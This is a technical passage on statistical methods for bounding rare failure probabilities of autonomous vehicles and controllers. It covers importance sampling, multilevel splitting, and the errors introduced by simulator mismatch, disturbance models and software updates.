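The proof in the first stage requires orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input causes a failure, making every component more extreme must also cause one. Every input milder than a safe one is therefore also safe, so each safe sample rules out failures in a whole box of inputs. The condition is plausible for a simple braking test, where a more extreme input has the car ahead start closer and brake harder. It fails for an autopilot that handles a hard scenario but not an easier one. The upper bound would then omit, without warning, a failure inside a box.

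The method also needs a known input distribution whose extreme values are sufficiently rare. Arief and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the number of samples needed to avoid seriously underestimating $p$ grows only as a power of $\ln(1/p)$. This growth rate does not provide a confidence limit for a particular set of samples.

In a two-dimensional test with 30,000 samples and probabilities as low as about $10^{-24}$, the upper and lower bounds always enclosed the reference value. A simpler version that used only the boxes gave upper bounds up to about 100 times higher. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A basic form of the cross-entropy method gave estimates about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%.

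### A finite-sample bound for importance sampling

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that an engineer can calculate from any number of samples. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the samples from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the original model, which limits every weight to $W=1/(1-\alpha)$. Let $Z_i$ be the weight of sample $i$ if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, with sample mean $\bar Z$ and sample variance $\hat V$. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

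$$p\le \bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}.$$

This is the formula from their proof. The statement of their theorem extends the square root over both terms, which gives a different result.

The samples must be independent, and the program must be able to compute both densities. The sampler must be fixed before the final draws, but the bound holds even if the sampler is poor. If it misses a region, the share of ordinary samples keeps the bound valid, and the last term covers failures too rare to appear among them. At 95% confidence that term is at least $8.6/N$, so even a perfect sampler cannot give a lower bound than this. Direct simulation with no failures gives a bound of $3/N$.

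The tests involved fairly common failures. In the first, a car braked behind another from a random starting distance and speed, and about 0.85% of the starts led to a collision. As $N$ grew, the importance sampling bound approached this value much faster than the bound from direct simulation. In the second, a simulated quadrotor had to stay within a height range, and the reference failure probability was 1.37%. With a million samples and $\beta=10^{-6}$, the importance sampling bound was 1.38% and the direct simulation bound was 1.43%.

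The next table gives estimates of what such bounds require when the failure probability is one in a million. These assume 95% confidence, an average that happens to equal the true value and, for importance sampling, a perfect sampler.

| Method | Runs for a bound at twice the true value | Runs for a bound 10% above it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 6 million | 300 million |
| Importance sampling with the finite-sample bound | 9 million | 90 million |
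| Ideal AMS with the Poisson interval | 1,200 | 61,000 |

For a rough bound, direct simulation is better than importance sampling with this guarantee. Ideal AMS needs thousands of times fewer runs, but that saving depends on the Poisson interval, which assumes the ideal case.

### Finite-sample bounds for splitting

There seems to be no comparable upper bound for splitting with an imperfect score. The Poisson interval is exact for any number of particles, but only in the ideal case. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2015) extends the normal approximation to any fixed number of discarded particles per round, again in the ideal case. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* also proves consistency and a normal limit for large samples. These results justify an interval when $N$ is large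 enough, but they don't establish how large $N$ must be for a given policy. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), which applies splitting to a driving controller, also relies on convergence as $N$ goes to infinity.

In their 2026 work on subset simulation for language models, Wang and colleagues prove a finite-sample result. They assume that the estimated fraction at each level is, on average, no higher than the true conditional probability. The ratio of the running estimate to the true value then does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about such processes, there is at most a 5% chance that the ratio ever reaches 20, even if the engineer decides during the run when to stop. An estimate of $9.5\times10^{-7}$ would show with 95% confidence that $p$ is above $4.8\times10^{-8}$, but it would give no upper limit on $p$.

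A useful upper bound cannot hold for every system and score. Two simulators could be identical except that one has a fault that causes failure at the first step in one encounter in 1,000. When AMS with 1,000 particles runs on the faulty simulator, the fault doesn't occur in 37% of runs, and these look exactly like runs on the sound simulator. A valid 95% bound may be below 1/1,000 in at most 5% of all runs on the faulty simulator. It can therefore be that low in at most 0.05/0.37, or 14%, of runs on the sound simulator. Any method that regularly gives bounds near one in a million from 1,000 particles depends on the assumption that such faults don't exist.

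### Differences between the simulator and the system

The braking test shows how much one wrong parameter can matter. Dietrich and colleagues began with a set of starting positions and speeds calculated to be safe for a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared. They found that 0.85% of those starts ended in a collision when the simulated car braked at only 3 metres per second squared, which a million collision-free runs with the stronger brakes would not have revealed.

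Li and colleagues mention that simulated autopilots sometimes have unrealistic acceleration or speed limits, which can lead to wrong conclusions about critical situations. They also distinguish nominal conditions, with no vehicle defects, from conditions such as a flat tyre or failed brakes. A bound on the failure probability from nominal tests doesn't cover those defects, so the engineer has to add their contribution to it.

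One way to allow for simulator error is to run the same encounters in the simulator and on a test track. If the real system fails where the simulator ends safely in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of encounters, then

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+\varepsilon.$$

But $n$ paired tests without such a disagreement show only that $\varepsilon$ is below $3/n$. Supporting a claim of one in a million this way would take three million track tests, as many as testing the real system directly would take.

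Field data can check part of a splitting estimate with less effort, because the estimate is a product of factors. If the danger walk described real traffic, 10,000 recorded encounters would include about 667 that reached level 4, 39 that reached level 8 and two or three that reached level 12. An engineer could check the first factor to within about 4% and the second to within about 16%. The data would provide almost no check on the final stages, where the simulator may be least accurate because engineers have seen few real cases.

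### Errors in the disturbance model

Small errors in the disturbance model multiply along a path to failure. If a failure needs five independent unusual events, each with a modelled probability of 1/16, the modelled failure probability is $(1/16)^5$, or about $9.5\times10^{-7}$. If each event is actually twice as likely, the failure probability is $2^5=32$ times higher, about one in 33,000. The sampling interval from the AMS run above extended only 21% above the estimate, so it would be far too narrow to cover an error of this size.

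Wrongly assuming independence can cause a larger error. Suppose each event still has a probability of 1/16 overall, but heavy rain, present in 10% of encounters, raises all five probabilities to 1/2. All five events then occur together in about 0.3% of encounters, about 3,300 times as often as the independent model predicts, and data on each event separately would not reveal the error.

The danger walk is similarly sensitive. If the chance of a rise is 0.35 instead of 1/3, the failure probability is 3.8 times higher, and at 0.40 it is 158 times higher.

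One way to allow for errors in the disturbance model is to report the worst-case failure probability over a family of plausible models. For example, if no disturbance at any step is more than 5% more likely than modelled, whatever happened earlier in the episode, then the true failure probability over 50 steps is at most $1.05^{50}$, or about 11, times the modelled one. This bound doesn't require the disturbances to be independent, but the factor grows quickly with the margin, reaching about 9,100 at 20%.

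A smaller family of models gives a more useful answer. The engineer can often examine a nearby model $d'$ without new simulations by averaging the likelihood ratio $d'(\tau)/d(\tau)$ over the failing trajectories sampled from the original model $d$. This average is the factor by which the failure probability changes under $d'$. It becomes unreliable when failures that are likely under $d'$ are rare in the sample.

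Field data can set the size of the family, because the disturbances that cause rare failures may be common even when the failures are hard to observe. On the danger walk, 10,000 recorded encounters contain about 30,000 steps. If one third of those steps are rises, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a rise is about 0.338. At that limit the failure probability is $1.37\times10^{-6}$, which is 43% above the original value. An AMS run at this limit with the same 21% sampling margin would give a bound of about $1.66\times10^{-6}$. The limit on the chance of a rise and the limit from the AMS run each have a 5% chance of being too low, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. Using 97.5% limits for both would restore 95%.

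This calculation works because the danger walk has only one unknown number and its steps are independent. For pilots or drivers, engineers also have to learn from data how disturbances depend on each other and on the situation. However much data they collect on ordinary disturbances, it won't reveal a disturbance that the model leaves out.

Field tests of the complete system need neither a simulator nor a disturbance model, provided that the test conditions match future use. However, if human drivers have about 1.5 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 200 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving system does better. Arief and colleagues give the rate of 1.5 as the human accident rate, but it fits fatal accidents rather than all accidents.

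### Changes to the policy after the test

The software would also have to stay the same for all 200 million miles. After an update, the old result applies only as far as the new policy behaves like the old one. If both policies face the same disturbances, then

$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+P(\text{the new policy fails and the old one does not}).$$

Running both policies on $n$ randomly sampled encounters bounds the last term by $3/n$ if no such case appears. This takes at least as much computation as starting again with direct simulation.

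The engineer can do better if the update affects only a known situation. Suppose the changed code runs in one encounter in 1,000, and the program has saved checkpoints from a random sample of the moments when that code first runs. If 3,000 continuations from separate checkpoints all finish without a failure, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the new code fails in less than one in 1,000 of those situations. The update therefore adds less than one in a million to the failure probability.

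This argument requires the two policies to behave identically everywhere else. An engineer can sometimes establish this for a rule-based program such as TCAS, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in every situation, so the engineer usually has to repeat the whole test.
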